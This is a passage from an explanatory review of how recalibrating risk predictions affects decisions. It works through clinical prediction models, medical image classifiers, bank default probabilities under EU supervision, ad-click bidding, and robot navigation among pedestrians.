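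| Cohort | Developed dysglycaemia | Cases predicted per 100 observed, before recalibration | Average calibration error afterwards (ICI) | Lowest threshold at which recalibrated models beat treating everybody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,607 Ghanaians, including migrants | 17.7% | 9 to 90 | 1.2–2.2% | About 10% |
| 515 Black South Africans in Soweto | 35.0% | 8 to 45 | 1.2–3.4% | About 30% |
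| 3,044 people in northern Sweden | 27.5% | 4 to 178 | 0.5–2.3% | About 22–25% |

Recalibration generally increased net benefit in all three cohorts. But in Soweto, the recalibrated models were useful only near the top of the range of thresholds the researchers considered relevant, about 10% to 35%. Below 30%, offering everyone advice and regular check-ups was at least as good as using the models. The cause is weak ranking, which recalibration can't change. Every AUC was below 0.7, and in a population where 35% develop the condition, such models can identify few people whose risk is below 20%.

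**Liver surgery.** POSSUM, a score from 1991, estimates the risk of complications after an operation, and a later version, P-POSSUM, estimates the risk of death. Bogovic, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and logistic recalibration of POSSUM and P-POSSUM*, recalibrated both for 194 patients who had part of their liver removed at a German hospital. The benefit depended on the outcome:

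| Outcome | Patients affected | Thresholds examined | Share of thresholds at which the recalibrated model beat treating everybody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinically relevant complications | 75.3% | 5–50% | 0% |
| Major complications | 37.6% | 5–50% | 76.3% |
| Death in hospital | 7.7% | 1–20% | 97.7% |

For clinically relevant complications, the model had the same average net benefit as treating everybody. When three quarters of patients have complications, it is hard to pick out a group whose risk is below 50%. For major complications, the model was barely better than a simple measure of how extensive the operation was, with an average net benefit of 0.176 against 0.173. The result for deaths looks better but is based on only 15 deaths. Bogovic and colleagues drew decision curves only for the recalibrated models, so the study can't show how much of any benefit came from recalibration.

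**Kawasaki disease** is a childhood illness that can cause dangerous bulges, called aneurysms, in the heart's arteries. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the larger aneurysms, which only 2.4% of the children in the training data had. To give the model more examples to learn from, they added artificial cases until the share was 49%. In new patients, the model then predicted about 18 aneurysms for each one that occurred (an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.054).

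Shifting the intercept corrected the ratio to 1.00. The calibration slope stayed at 0.94 because the shift moved every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The Brier score fell from 0.201 to 0.022, but giving every child the average risk would also score 0.022. At a second hospital, where 9.7% of children had the larger aneurysms, a separate recalibration moved the ratio from 0.21 to 1.00 and the Brier score from 0.241 to 0.089. Giving every child there the average risk would have scored 0.088. Nearly all the improvement in Brier score therefore came from correcting the overall level of predicted risk.

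Of the four teams, only Zhang and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity, and they do so at a single cut-off, not before and after recalibration. Their figures imply that the model found 11 of 16 aneurysms at the first hospital, with about 200 false alarms, and 27 of 43 at the second, with 150. The cut-off seems to have been about 50% on the original scale, which corresponds to roughly 3% after recalibration. Doctors using the recalibrated model would have to lower the cut-off to match, because at 50% they would flag almost nobody and miss nearly every aneurysm.

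### Fitting best near the threshold

Mishra and colleagues do report errors before and after recalibrating an American calculator of 10-year cardiovascular disease risk. Doctors used the calculator with a guideline that recommended statins for patients whose estimated risk was above 7.5%. That threshold implies that the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke is about 12 times the harm of treating someone needlessly.

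Standard logistic recalibration treats all patients alike, so those far from the threshold can dominate the fit, although small corrections to their predictions change no decisions. Mishra and colleagues prove that, if higher predictions always mean higher risks, a model has the highest net benefit that any recalibration can achieve exactly when it is calibrated at the threshold. They propose two ways to aim for this:

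- **Weighted recalibration** gives more weight to patients whose observed event rate, read from a smooth calibration curve, is close to the threshold.
- **Constrained recalibration** considers only those intercepts and slopes that bring net benefit within one standard error of the estimated maximum. From these, it chooses the pair that best fits all the patients.

Trying every possible cut-off on the original predictions, with the harms and benefits held fixed, gives an estimate of the maximum. This also shows whether a special method is worthwhile. In a large American cohort study, standard recalibration came close to the maximum for the 4,830 eligible people as a whole, but not for the 538 Black men among them. The calculator predicted an average risk of 12.5% for these men, but only 7.1% had an event.

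The table gives approximate numbers of men, calculated from the rates reported in the study. Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by the event rate, so a perfect model would score 1. The second column shows the original prediction that each method turns into 7.5%.

| Version | Equivalent cut-off on the original scale | Missed events, out of 38 | Men treated needlessly, out of 500 | Standardised net benefit |
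| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 7.5% | 5 | 325 | 0.175 |
| Standard recalibration | 13.4% | 17 | 175 | 0.165 |
| Weighted | 11.4% | 9 | 215 | 0.295 |
| Constrained | 13.1% | 16 | 177 | 0.211 |

Standard recalibration made the average prediction much more accurate, but it more than tripled the number of men who would have had a heart attack or stroke after not being recommended statins. It also spared 150 men needless treatment. Under the guideline's weights, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Weighted recalibration kept most of the reduction in needless treatment and added far fewer missed events, but it still missed more than the original calculator.

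These numbers are too small to show which method is best. The 95% interval for net benefit is 0.013 to 0.577 with the weighted version and −0.082 to 0.411 with standard recalibration. Simulations provide stronger evidence, because Mishra and colleagues could test each version on a million artificial patients. In one example, the model understated risk near a 30% threshold and overstated it elsewhere. Fitting the adjustment on 5,000 patients raised standardised net benefit from 0.430 to 0.455 with standard recalibration and to about 0.50 with either new method. With 500 patients, the weighted method did no better than the standard one, and the constrained method did only slightly better.

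Both methods accept worse calibration far from the threshold, which is sensible if the model supports only one decision. If the clinic also uses the predictions to tell patients their risk, or to decide on a second treatment with a different threshold, standard recalibration may be safer.

### The dispute over routine recalibration

The falls, diabetes and liver studies recommend recalibrating a model before using it in a new place. The 2019 guidance by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues advises researchers to consider updating a poorly calibrated model. Recalibrating by fitting an intercept and slope is easy and takes much less data than building a new model. Even opponents of routine recalibration accept that miscalibration can lead to harmful decisions.

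Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to adjusting a model without first asking why it is wrong. They imagine a model from Hospital A that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Researchers at Hospital B find it miscalibrated because their pathologists assess tumours differently, and they recalibrate it. Whether this helps depends on facts that the calibration plot doesn't show:

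- If Hospital B's method is unusual, most other hospitals should keep the original model.
- If Hospital A's method is the unusual one, most should use the recalibrated version.
- If both methods are common, each hospital needs the version that matches its own laboratory.
- If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the recalibrated version will soon be wrong even at Hospital B.

One prostate cancer model understated risk, perhaps because doctors had started taking 12 tissue samples per biopsy instead of six and so found more cancers. Differences in how family history was recorded may also have contributed. The trial behind the model had asked every participant about it, while ordinary clinics tend to note only striking cases, such as a close relative who died young. A family history in a clinic's records therefore indicates a higher risk than one in the trial data. Shifting the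 model's intercept would correct the total number of predicted cancers, but the model would still give family history too little weight.

Swaminathan and colleagues also question what "local" recalibration means. Patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and most of these could never collect enough data to recalibrate a model themselves. Knowing that a model fails wherever doctors take more biopsy samples would help all of them.

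Recalibrating a model can put patients at risk, depending on why its predictions were off. One model of heart disease and diabetes overstated risk in a later population, partly because more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs. If researchers lower the predictions to match, doctors may conclude that these patients don't need the drugs that are keeping their risk low. Mishra and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by defining risk as an untreated patient's chance of an event, but routine hospital records rarely show what would have happened to treated patients without treatment.

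The 2026 studies include examples that favour each side. In the Kawasaki study, the researchers knew that their artificial cases had inflated the predictions, so correcting the intercept was clearly right at the first hospital. They also recalibrated at the second hospital, although they couldn't explain why the larger aneurysms were four times as common there. In the Swedish diabetes cohort, one model predicted 78% too many cases without HDL cholesterol, a protective factor that the researchers left out because most participants had no measurement of it. Among the 664 participants with a measurement, the full model predicted 26% too few cases. An adjustment fitted without HDL would therefore make the predictions much too low if a clinic started measuring it.

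In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once researchers have looked for the cause of the miscalibration, and they think even a partial explanation is useful. Mishra and colleagues, who design recalibration methods, agree that it shouldn't be automatic. The practical disagreement is about what to do when nobody can find the cause. Swaminathan and colleagues don't weigh the harm to patients who receive wrong predictions while the investigation continues. Adjusting the model temporarily, and checking it again after any change in tests or treatment, seems better than leaving a large known error in place.

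### Training image classifiers to avoid severe mistakes

Another way to reduce missed disease is to penalise it directly during training. Standard training uses log loss, which doesn't distinguish between confusing two kinds of harmless mole and mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) multiplies an image classifier's loss by 20 when the model currently classes a malignant image as benign, and by 5 when it classes a benign image as malignant. Other images keep their normal weight. Despite its name, the method does not aim to make predicted probabilities match event rates.

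They compared it with focal loss, a common training method that gives more weight to difficult images, using two types of neural network. ResNet-50 is an older design that combines information from small patches of the image, and ViT-B16 is a transformer. Each cell lists the focal loss result first.

| Images | Network | Malignant images classed as benign | Accuracy over all classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
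| Brain scans | ResNet-50 | 0% to 0% | 99.5% to 99.3% |
| Brain scans | ViT-B16 | 0.20% to 0.10% | 99.0% to 98.6% |
| Breast tissue | ResNet-50 | 2.95% to 2.36% | 53.8% to 56.0% |
| Breast tissue | ViT-B16 | 0.89% to 0.59% | 54.8% to 47.8% |
| Prostate tissue | ResNet-50 | 9.07% to 6.23% | 63.6% to 69.3% |
| Prostate tissue | ViT-B16 | 10.69% to 0.81% | 71.1% to 57.8% |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | 39.41% to 18.24% | 80.9% to 76.1% |
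| Skin lesions | ViT-B16 | 43.32% to 24.10% | 76.3% to 69.0% |

(For the brain scans, any tumour counts as malignant and "no tumour" as benign.)

The largest relative reduction, 92% for prostate tissue, came with a 13-point drop in accuracy. With ResNet-50, missed malignant skin lesions fell from 121 to 56, while false alarms rose from 176 to 252. Most clinics would accept 76 more false alarms in exchange for 65 fewer misses.

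A clinic might have achieved much the same result by keeping the ordinary model and lowering the probability at which it treats a lesion as malignant, which also leads to fewer misses and more false alarms. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates don't make that comparison or report an AUC for benign against malignant lesions, so it is unclear whether their models separate the two groups any better. In another setting, with a penalty of 20 for misses and no extra penalty for false alarms, their model missed only 3.6% of malignant skin lesions but called most images malignant.

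They give no calibration results either. The heavy penalty for misses may well inflate the predicted probability of cancer, as extra weight on the rarer outcome did in the models that AI agents built. They say label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities, improved calibration, but give no figures. The model trained this way missed 38.4% of malignant skin lesions, compared with 39.1% for standard training. If calibration did improve, the improvement hardly changed the number of missed cancers.

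In another 2026 study, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, leave the trained classifier alone and correct its output in three steps:

1. A second model looks at the classifier's probabilities and predicts whether its answer is wrong.
2. If so, a third model predicts whether the mistake is mild, such as confusing two benign lesions, or severe, meaning a confusion between benign and malignant.
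3. If it predicts a severe mistake, the system switches to the most probable class on the other side of the benign–malignant divide.

The extra steps take about 0.1 milliseconds per image. Severe mistakes fell by 34.1% on skin lesions and by 12.6% on prostate tissue, but the two kinds of severe mistake changed very differently:

| Images | Malignant classed as benign | Benign classed as malignant |
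| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions | 67 to 70 | 153 to 75 |
| Prostate tissue | 136 to 115 | 55 to 52 |

On skin lesions, the entire improvement came from fewer false alarms, while missed malignant lesions rose slightly. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates suggest that some severe mistakes became milder ones, such as naming the wrong type of cancer. That fits the prostate results, but on skin lesions, confusions between types of cancer fell from 30 to 27, and the extra mild mistakes were all among benign lesions. Halving the false alarms could spare many people a biopsy, but it would not help a clinic that wants to miss fewer melanomas.

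This study didn't measure calibration either, and lists it as a topic for future work. Both methods change the errors a model makes, but whether they make its probabilities more or less accurate is unknown. If a clinic also wants to show patients a percentage or apply a guideline's threshold, it would have to check calibration separately, perhaps recalibrate, and then count misses again at the new threshold.

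### Effects on patients

These recalibration and image studies all used stored records or images, and none followed patients whose doctors used the new predictions. The decision curves assume that every doctor follows the threshold, although people often depart from the probabilities they see. Net benefit also counts finding a case as a success whether or not the treatment works, so a man who gets statins because of a risk score counts as a success even if he then has a heart attack.

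According to Chen and colleagues, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for England and Wales, advises against routinely using stand-alone tools to predict older adults' risk of falling. NICE cites limited evidence that these tools improve outcomes beyond a thorough assessment of each person. Chen and colleagues see eFalls as a way to decide who should get such an assessment first, and a trial could test that use.

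A trial that counted only falls would have to be very large. About 21 in 1,000 people in the cohort had a fall. If recalibration brought two more of those 21 into a prevention programme, and the programme prevented a quarter of their falls, the rate would drop by 0.5 per 1,000. A trial would need about 1.3 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A smaller trial could test whether doctors offer preventive care to different people after recalibration, and whether those people accept it. Researchers would then have to rely on separate trials of the prevention programme to estimate the effect on falls.

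## Credit: default probabilities, lending errors and losses

Banks estimate each borrower's probability of default, usually over the next year. They use it to approve or refuse loans, set interest rates, and calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses. Even when miscalibration doesn't change any approvals, it can lead a bank to charge the wrong interest rate or hold the wrong amount of capital.

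### Approval, pricing and capital

Suppose a lender earns a margin of 5 on every 100 it lends to people who repay, after its own costs, and loses 45 if the borrower defaults. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit per 100 lent is

(1 − p) × 5 − p × 45 = 5 − 50p

so lending pays when p is below 10%. The general threshold formula gives the same answer, with a cost of 5 for a false alarm and 45 for a miss.

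Now suppose the model predicts an 8% default risk for each of 1,000 applicants, but 12% of them would default. The lender approves them all, expecting to earn 1 per 100 lent, but loses 1 per 100 instead. If recalibration corrects the probability to 12%, the lender refuses them and avoids the loss. Refusing them prevents 120 defaults but turns away 880 people who would have repaid.

The opposite error is to predict a 12% default rate for 1,000 applicants of whom only 8% would default. Correcting it leads the lender to approve them, which earns 1 per 100 lent but adds 80 defaults. Better calibration raises profit in both cases but reduces the number of bad loans only in the first.

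A lender that approves the best-ranked 70% of applicants doesn't need calibrated probabilities to choose them, because only their order matters. But without calibrated probabilities, it wouldn't know whether the last people it approved were worth lending to.

Pricing depends on the probability itself. To break even on a borrower with default probability p, the lender needs a margin per 100 lent of

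45p / (1 − p)

If the model predicts a 2% default rate and the true rate is 4%, the lender charges 0.92 per 100 lent when it needs 1.88, and loses 0.92 per 100 lent. Both rates are far below the 10% threshold, so this error would not affect approval.

Capital also changes with every change in the probability. The international Basel rules let authorised banks calculate their capital requirements from their own default probabilities. For a residential mortgage, the requirement per unit lent is

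L × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √0.85) − p]

where L is the share of the loan that the bank loses on default and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term in the square brackets is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The formula subtracts p because banks are expected to cover ordinary losses in other ways, such as through the interest they charge.

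If the loss given default (L) is 20%, a bank must hold capital of about 2.0 per 100 lent when the default probability is 1%, and 3.1 when it is 2%. A bank that reports 1% when the true figure is 2% therefore holds about a third less capital than it should, and it may not notice until a recession.

### How supervisors test default probabilities

EU law requires banks to add a "margin of conservatism", which reflects the likely estimation error, to the default probabilities they use to calculate capital requirements (Wosnitza, 2022, *Calibration alternatives to logistic regression*). Banks may leave this margin out of the probabilities they use for their own decisions. In the loan example, a bank might estimate a borrower's probability of default at 9% but use 12% for capital. If it also used 12% for approval, it would refuse a loan with an expected profit of 0.5 per 100.

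The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Under the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), banks report separately on calibration, ranking, stability and the process of assigning ratings. They test the default probability they use for capital, including the margin of conservatism. They leave out customers whose ratings are more than a year old, but report these customers' predicted risk and number of defaults separately.

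The bank's own validation staff then assess the model by how much its faults could change risk-weighted exposure, the total used to calculate capital requirements. A change of 5% to 10% in either direction counts as a major deficiency, and 10% or more as a severe one. For the mortgages above, correcting the reported default probability from 2% to 2.35% would be enough to make the deficiency severe.

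A common test of calibration is the binomial test, which banks and supervisors can apply to each rating grade, a group of borrowers with the same reported default probability. Suppose a grade has 1,000 borrowers and a reported probability of 2%, and 30 of them default instead of the expected 20. If 2% is right and defaults are independent, the chance of 30 or more defaults is about 2%, so the grade fails at the usual 5% level. The Jeffreys test instead calculates the probability, given the observed defaults, that the true rate is no higher than the reported one. For D defaults among N borrowers, this is the cumulative Beta distribution with parameters D + 0.5 and N − D + 0.5, evaluated at the reported probability. In this example it is also just under 2%.

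Defaults are correlated because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. If the correlation between borrowers' finances is 0.05, even a very large grade with a true long-run default rate of 2% has a rate above 3% in about one year in six. Default rates also tend to stay high or low for several years, so three bad years in a row are weaker evidence than three separate bad years.

In *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues at the European Banking Authority (EBA) corrected the binomial test for both kinds of dependence. They applied the corrected test to EU banks' loans to small and medium-sized companies, using data from 2017 to 2024. The paper gives their own views, not the EBA's.

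| Result | Standard binomial test | Corrected for dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of lending in grades with understated risk | 16.7% | 2.9–3.5% |
| Fall in banks' overall Tier 1 capital ratio after recalibrating those grades | 10.3 basis points | As little as 3.8 basis points |

The Tier 1 ratio is a bank's core capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets, and a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. A ratio of 15% would therefore fall to about 14.9% at most. This effect on the banking system is small, but the average can hide a weak bank, and one bank's spare capital can't cover another's losses.

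These tests detect only understated risk. Reported probabilities were on average 1.5 times the observed default rates, but the ratio was around 0.5 or lower for a tenth of banks and around 7 or higher for another tenth. A single year's ratio proves little, because the reported probabilities are meant to match a long-run average. Still, a bank whose probabilities are seven times too high would pass the tests, although its capital costs might lead it to lend less or charge more. Casellina and colleagues found that the share of lending with understated risk fell over time, probably because of better data and larger margins of conservatism. Larger margins make the probabilities safer for the bank's creditors but not more accurate.

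Supervisors also compare estimates between banks. The EBA's *Guidelines on PD and LGD estimation* (2017) followed evidence that these estimates varied because of differences in definitions and modelling choices as well as in risk. The EBA (2026) reported in June 2026 that the variation in default probabilities had fallen for some types of lending between 2015 and 2024, and that margins of conservatism explained part of the remaining variation. Closer agreement is reassuring, but the banks' estimates could all be wrong in the same direction.

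In February, a discussion paper from the EBA (2026) proposed a simpler way to set the margin. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks, argued in its *Response to EBA discussion paper on simplifying the credit risk framework* (2026) that statistical requirements designed for portfolios with many defaults force banks to be too cautious about portfolios with very few. Default rates in such portfolios are indeed hard to estimate. If none of a bank's 100 large corporate borrowers defaulted last year, a true default rate of almost 3% would still be compatible with the data at the 95% level. The banks want more room for expert judgement, but that would make their estimates harder for outsiders to check.

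### Recalibrating before anyone has defaulted

The recalibration methods described earlier need cases with known outcomes, but a bank often has to recalibrate for its current borrowers a year or more before it knows who will default. It may have a forecast of the overall default rate, from economists or a stress test, and it has to adjust the individual probabilities until their average matches it.

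Tasche (2025) points out in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that this problem has no unique solution. Suppose a bank expects 2% of its mortgage borrowers to default, and its model divides them into a safer half and a riskier half. Each of the three versions below has the right average of 2%. The capital figures come from the mortgage formula, again assuming a 20% loss on default.

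| Safer half | Riskier half | Average | Capital per 100 lent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 3.13 |
| 1% | 3% | 2% | 2.99 |
| 0.2% | 3.8% | 2% | 2.60 |

The capital formula is concave over this range, meaning that each extra percentage point of default probability adds less capital than the one before. Spreading the probabilities out therefore lowers the total requirement. The choice also affects prices, because the break-even margin for the safer half is 0.20 per 100 lent in the second version and 0.04 in the third.

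Tasche compared eight methods on an artificial example with 17 possible credit scores. The training data had a default rate of 1% and an AUC of 0.802. The new borrowers had a very different spread of scores and an expected default rate of 5%. The implied AUC in the table is the AUC the model would have if the new probabilities were right. The average square root is a proxy for a concave capital formula, so a higher value means more capital.

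| Method | Average probability | Implied AUC | Average square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply each probability by a constant, with a cap at 100% | 5.0% | 0.950 | 0.132 |
| Multiply the odds by the ratio of new to old default odds | 6.0% | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Multiply the odds by whatever constant gives 5% | 5.0% | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| Logistic curve fitted to the probability itself | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.179 |
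| Platt formula, using the log-odds | 5.0% | 0.803 | 0.192 |
| Three other methods that match the AUC | 4.9–5.0% | 0.799–0.802 | 0.191–0.192 |

The second method is the same as Calzone's prevalence adjustment. It missed the 5% target because it assumes that defaulters and non-defaulters each have the same spread of scores as before, which was not true here. The first and third methods reached the target, but only by implying that the model had become much better at ranking borrowers, which nothing in the data supports.

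The last five methods avoid this by choosing parameters to match two targets, the expected default rate and the AUC from the training data. For the Platt formula, this means solving for a and b without any new outcomes. Four of the five gave almost identical results, with an average square root 45% higher than under capped multiplication.

Tasche concludes that the AUC-matching methods can give suitably cautious results for capital, but they depend on the model ranking the new borrowers as well as it ranked the old ones. If ranking has got worse, for example because a recession is hitting borrowers who used to be safe, the true probabilities are closer together and even these methods would give too little capital. The bank can check the ranking only once defaults have occurred. The example also doesn't show which method is most accurate, because it doesn't include any defaults or repayments.

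### What the loan benchmarks measured

Older benchmarks on real loans show that recalibration often improves default probabilities, but they measure the improvement with statistical scores rather than money. *Approaches for credit scorecard calibration* (Bequé, Coussement and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of calibrating credit scores. According to Wosnitza, the study found that recalibration consistently improved the Brier score without harming the ranking, and that curved adjustments suited machine-learning models especially well.

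Fonseca and Lopes (2017), in *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling*, used 18 sets of consumer loans, with a median default rate of around 6%. They trained each model on the oldest 60% of the loans, recalibrated it on the next 20% and tested it on the newest 20%, which is more realistic than a random split.

Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in about a quarter of cases for random forests, and slightly more often for gradient boosting (both methods combine many decision trees). Platt scaling hardly helped logistic regression. Isotonic regression did better overall and improved logistic regression in more than three quarters of cases. Some of the differences Fonseca and Lopes found may be differences in ranking, although they treat the Brier score as a pure measure of calibration.

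Wosnitza's own study for the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, used data from one European bank, with about 2,450 defaulters and 277,000 other borrowers. It tested three alternatives to logistic regression, all based on the cumulative accuracy profile, a curve that shows what share of all defaults comes from the riskiest 10% of borrowers, the riskiest 20%, and so on. The default probability at any point on the curve is the slope there multiplied by the overall default rate. If one band contains 10% of the borrowers and 30% of the defaults, for example, its slope is 3, so its default rate is three times the average of 0.88%, or 2.6%.

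Only one of the three alternatives beat logistic regression, with a median improvement of less than 0.5% in the Brier score and the log loss. The improvement was statistically significant only for medium-sized training samples. Each random split kept the default rate the same in the training and test data, which makes calibration easier than it is when the economy changes. Wosnitza argues that even small gains could improve pricing and give a large lender a competitive advantage, but did not calculate profits. Manokhin and Grønhaug did not calculate profits either in their 2026 tabular benchmark, which covered many kinds of data.

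Some credit studies measure financial results, but they change more than the calibration. *Development and application of consumer credit scoring models* (2014) proposed choosing both the model and its cut-off by expected profit, which earned more on loans from a government institution than choosing them by accuracy or AUC. *Nonlinear relationships in a logistic model of default* reports lower total misclassification costs at a German retailer when curves replaced straight-line relationships in a default model. Neither result shows what recalibrating an existing model would earn, because a new model can also rank borrowers better.

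### Profits from recalibrated click predictions

*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, October 2026) does isolate the effect of recalibration on profit, in online advertising. Liu tested models that predict whether someone will click on an advert, using data on 40 million adverts shown over ten days in 2014, of which 17% got a click. Liu trained three models on five days of data, tested them on each of the next four days, then repeated this starting one day later. Before each test day, Liu recalibrated the models on the latest six hours of data, using Platt scaling and, separately, isotonic regression. This gave 48 comparisons.

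Recalibration increased ECE in 16 of the 48 cases, and in the worst case more than doubled it. Often the models had predicted too few clicks during the six hours but too many on the following day, so the correction went in the wrong direction. Large samples did not prevent this by themselves, since each six-hour sample held at least 600,000 adverts. Using twelve hours instead of six reduced the number of harmful cases from 13–17 out of 36 to 3–5, depending on the training run. A sample of about 5% of the data, spread over the same twelve hours, kept 88% of the benefit of using twelve hours rather than one. A lender with a million loans from a single prosperous year may have a similar problem, because more loans from that year would not show how borrowers behave in a recession.

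Liu then simulated an auction in which each model bid its predicted click probability for every advert, with a click worth 1. The highest bidder won and paid the competing price. Compared with the original predictions, recalibration changed profit by between −0.207% and +0.263%. In 40 of the 48 cases, profit and ECE moved in opposite directions. But for one model and day, the two methods raised ECE by almost the same amount, yet one reduced profit by 0.15% and the other increased it by 0.15%.

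The effects are small partly because of how the auction works. If the true click probability is c and the model bids b, the outcome changes only when the competing price lies between them. The average profit lost is approximately

½ × f × (b − c)²

where f is the density of competing prices near c. Halving the error halves the number of wrong results and also halves the average loss from each, so the total loss falls by three quarters. A bidder who knew in advance which adverts would get a click would have earned 1.75 to 1.97 times as much as the original models. Recalibration can't supply that information.

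Lending resembles this auction if applicants' risks are spread evenly around the threshold, because correcting the probabilities then changes only close calls, and each of those costs little. Correction can matter more when a large group shares nearly the same probability. In the loan example, correcting the default probability from 8% to 12% avoids a loss of 1 per 100 on the whole group. The error in that example is also larger, at 4 percentage points, while the average error in Liu's main test was never much above 1 point.

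Several other differences make the percentages a poor guide to lending profits. A default costs nine times as much as the margin on a good loan, and many defaults can occur together. A lender that sets its own prices can also attract the borrowers whose risk it has understated, because other lenders will charge them more. A lender may also wait a year or longer to learn whether its recalibration was right, whereas a click happens within moments.

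### Applicants the lender refused

Liu could calculate the profit from every bid because the data recorded whether each advert got a click. A lender, however, sees repayments only from people it approved. It finds out from its losses if approved applicants with a predicted default rate of 8% actually default at 12%, but it has no record to show that rejected applicants with a predicted rate of 12% would have defaulted at 8%. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated on the loans a lender made and still overstate the risk of everyone the lender rejected.

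Recalibration can make such a mistake permanent. Suppose a lender approves a group of borrowers with a predicted default rate of 8%, but 12% of them default during a recession. The lender raises its estimate and stops lending to the group. If the group's true risk later falls to 7%, the lender has no new loans from which to learn this.

The few exceptions that a lender does approve can be misleading too. For example, a model might correctly predict a 12% default risk for a group of 1,000 applicants. Loan officers approve 100 of them because they have good references, and five of those default. A developer who looks only at the loan records sees a 5% default rate and might lower the prediction for the whole group. The lender would then approve all 1,000, of whom 120 would default, and lose 1 per 100 lent. The 5% rate was correct for applicants with good references, but the other 900 had a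 risk of 12.8%.

A lender could learn more by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If 60 of 500 such loans defaulted, the observed default rate would be 12%, but the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 15%. That range includes the 10% threshold, so the experiment would not settle whether the lender should approve the group. It would also give loans to some people who can't repay them. Records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders can help, but they exist only for those who got a loan elsewhere, perhaps on different terms.

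Wrong refusals also harm applicants, and the lender's accounts don't include that harm. In the group refused at a predicted risk of 12%, the true risk was 8%, so 920 of every 1,000 people would have repaid. The lender gives up an expected profit of £50 on each £5,000 loan, but an applicant who needed the money to keep a business open could lose far more.

The threshold changes if the lender counts these harms. Let h be the harm to a refused applicant who would have repaid, and d the harm to a borrower who defaults, both per 100 lent. Lending is then worthwhile when the risk of default is below

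(5 + h) / (50 + h + d)

If h is 5 and d is zero, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%, and the lender should approve many more people. But borrowers who default can lose their savings or home. If d is 45 to account for that harm, the threshold returns to 10%.

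## Driving and robot navigation: calibrated predictions and collisions

In a self-driving car, a detector estimates where a pedestrian is, a predictor uses that estimate to predict where the pedestrian will be in a few seconds, and a planner chooses a path that leaves a safety margin based on the prediction's uncertainty. If that uncertainty is misestimated, the margin will be too small or too large.

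### From predicted spread to safety margin

Take a car that will pass a pedestrian in two seconds. The detector's estimate of the pedestrian's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The pedestrian's sideways speed is uncertain by 0.2 metres per second, which adds 0.4 metres over two seconds. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the combined spread is

√(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45 metres

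To keep the chance of contact at 1%, the planner has to leave a gap of 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.04 metres, between the car's body and the predicted position of the pedestrian's body. The table shows what happens when the predictor reports a different spread but the true spread stays the same.

| Predicted spread | Margin | Actual chance of contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 m (correct) | 1.04 m | 1% |
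| 0.40 m (ignores the detector's error) | 0.93 m | 1.9% |
| 0.22 m (half the true spread) | 0.52 m | 12% |
| 0.89 m (twice the true spread) | 2.08 m | About 2 in a million |

Halving the spread makes contact 12 times as likely as the planner's limit allows. Doubling it almost rules out contact, but the car then needs over 2 metres of free space. In a street with only 1.5 metres to spare, it would have to wait behind the pedestrian or move into the oncoming lane, where it could meet another vehicle.

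### Robots among pedestrians

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also used Gaussian path predictors to steer a simulated robot through recorded crowds. They trained four predictor designs in two ways. The usual method minimises the log loss of the true positions. Their own method, published in March 2026, penalises both errors in the predicted position and differences between the predicted regions' stated and actual coverage.

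The planner was a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of movement and carries out only the first step. The robot had to cross each scene from one side or corner to the opposite one. The table shows results averaged over the four predictors. Calibration error is the average gap between expected and actual coverage over 100 confidence levels. Changes are measured from the usual training to the new training.

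| Recorded scene | Scenarios | Calibration error | Runs with a collision | Travel time | Path length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETH | 44 | 0.12 to 0.09 | 12.5% to 10.3% | +8% | +4% |
| Hotel | 64 | 0.13 to 0.09 | 10.0% to 10.8% | +15% | +2% |
| Zara | 108 | 0.13 to 0.05 | 17.8% to 14.5% | +27% | +10% |
| University | 52 | 0.11 to 0.04 | 21.0% to 14.8% | +3% | +2% |

These rates imply about 168 collisions before and 139 after, over 1,072 runs with each kind of training. The robot got stuck about as often as before, but it took a longer path in 15 of the 16 comparisons and more time in 13.

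Collisions fell in all ten comparisons where calibration error fell by at least 0.038, and in none of the other six. But calibration may not be the cause, because the new training also changed how accurately the models predicted positions. In the ETH scene, with one predictor, the collision rate fell from 20% to 9%, while the average position error rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres and the travel time doubled. Vague predictions may also reduce collisions by making a robot keep away from people.

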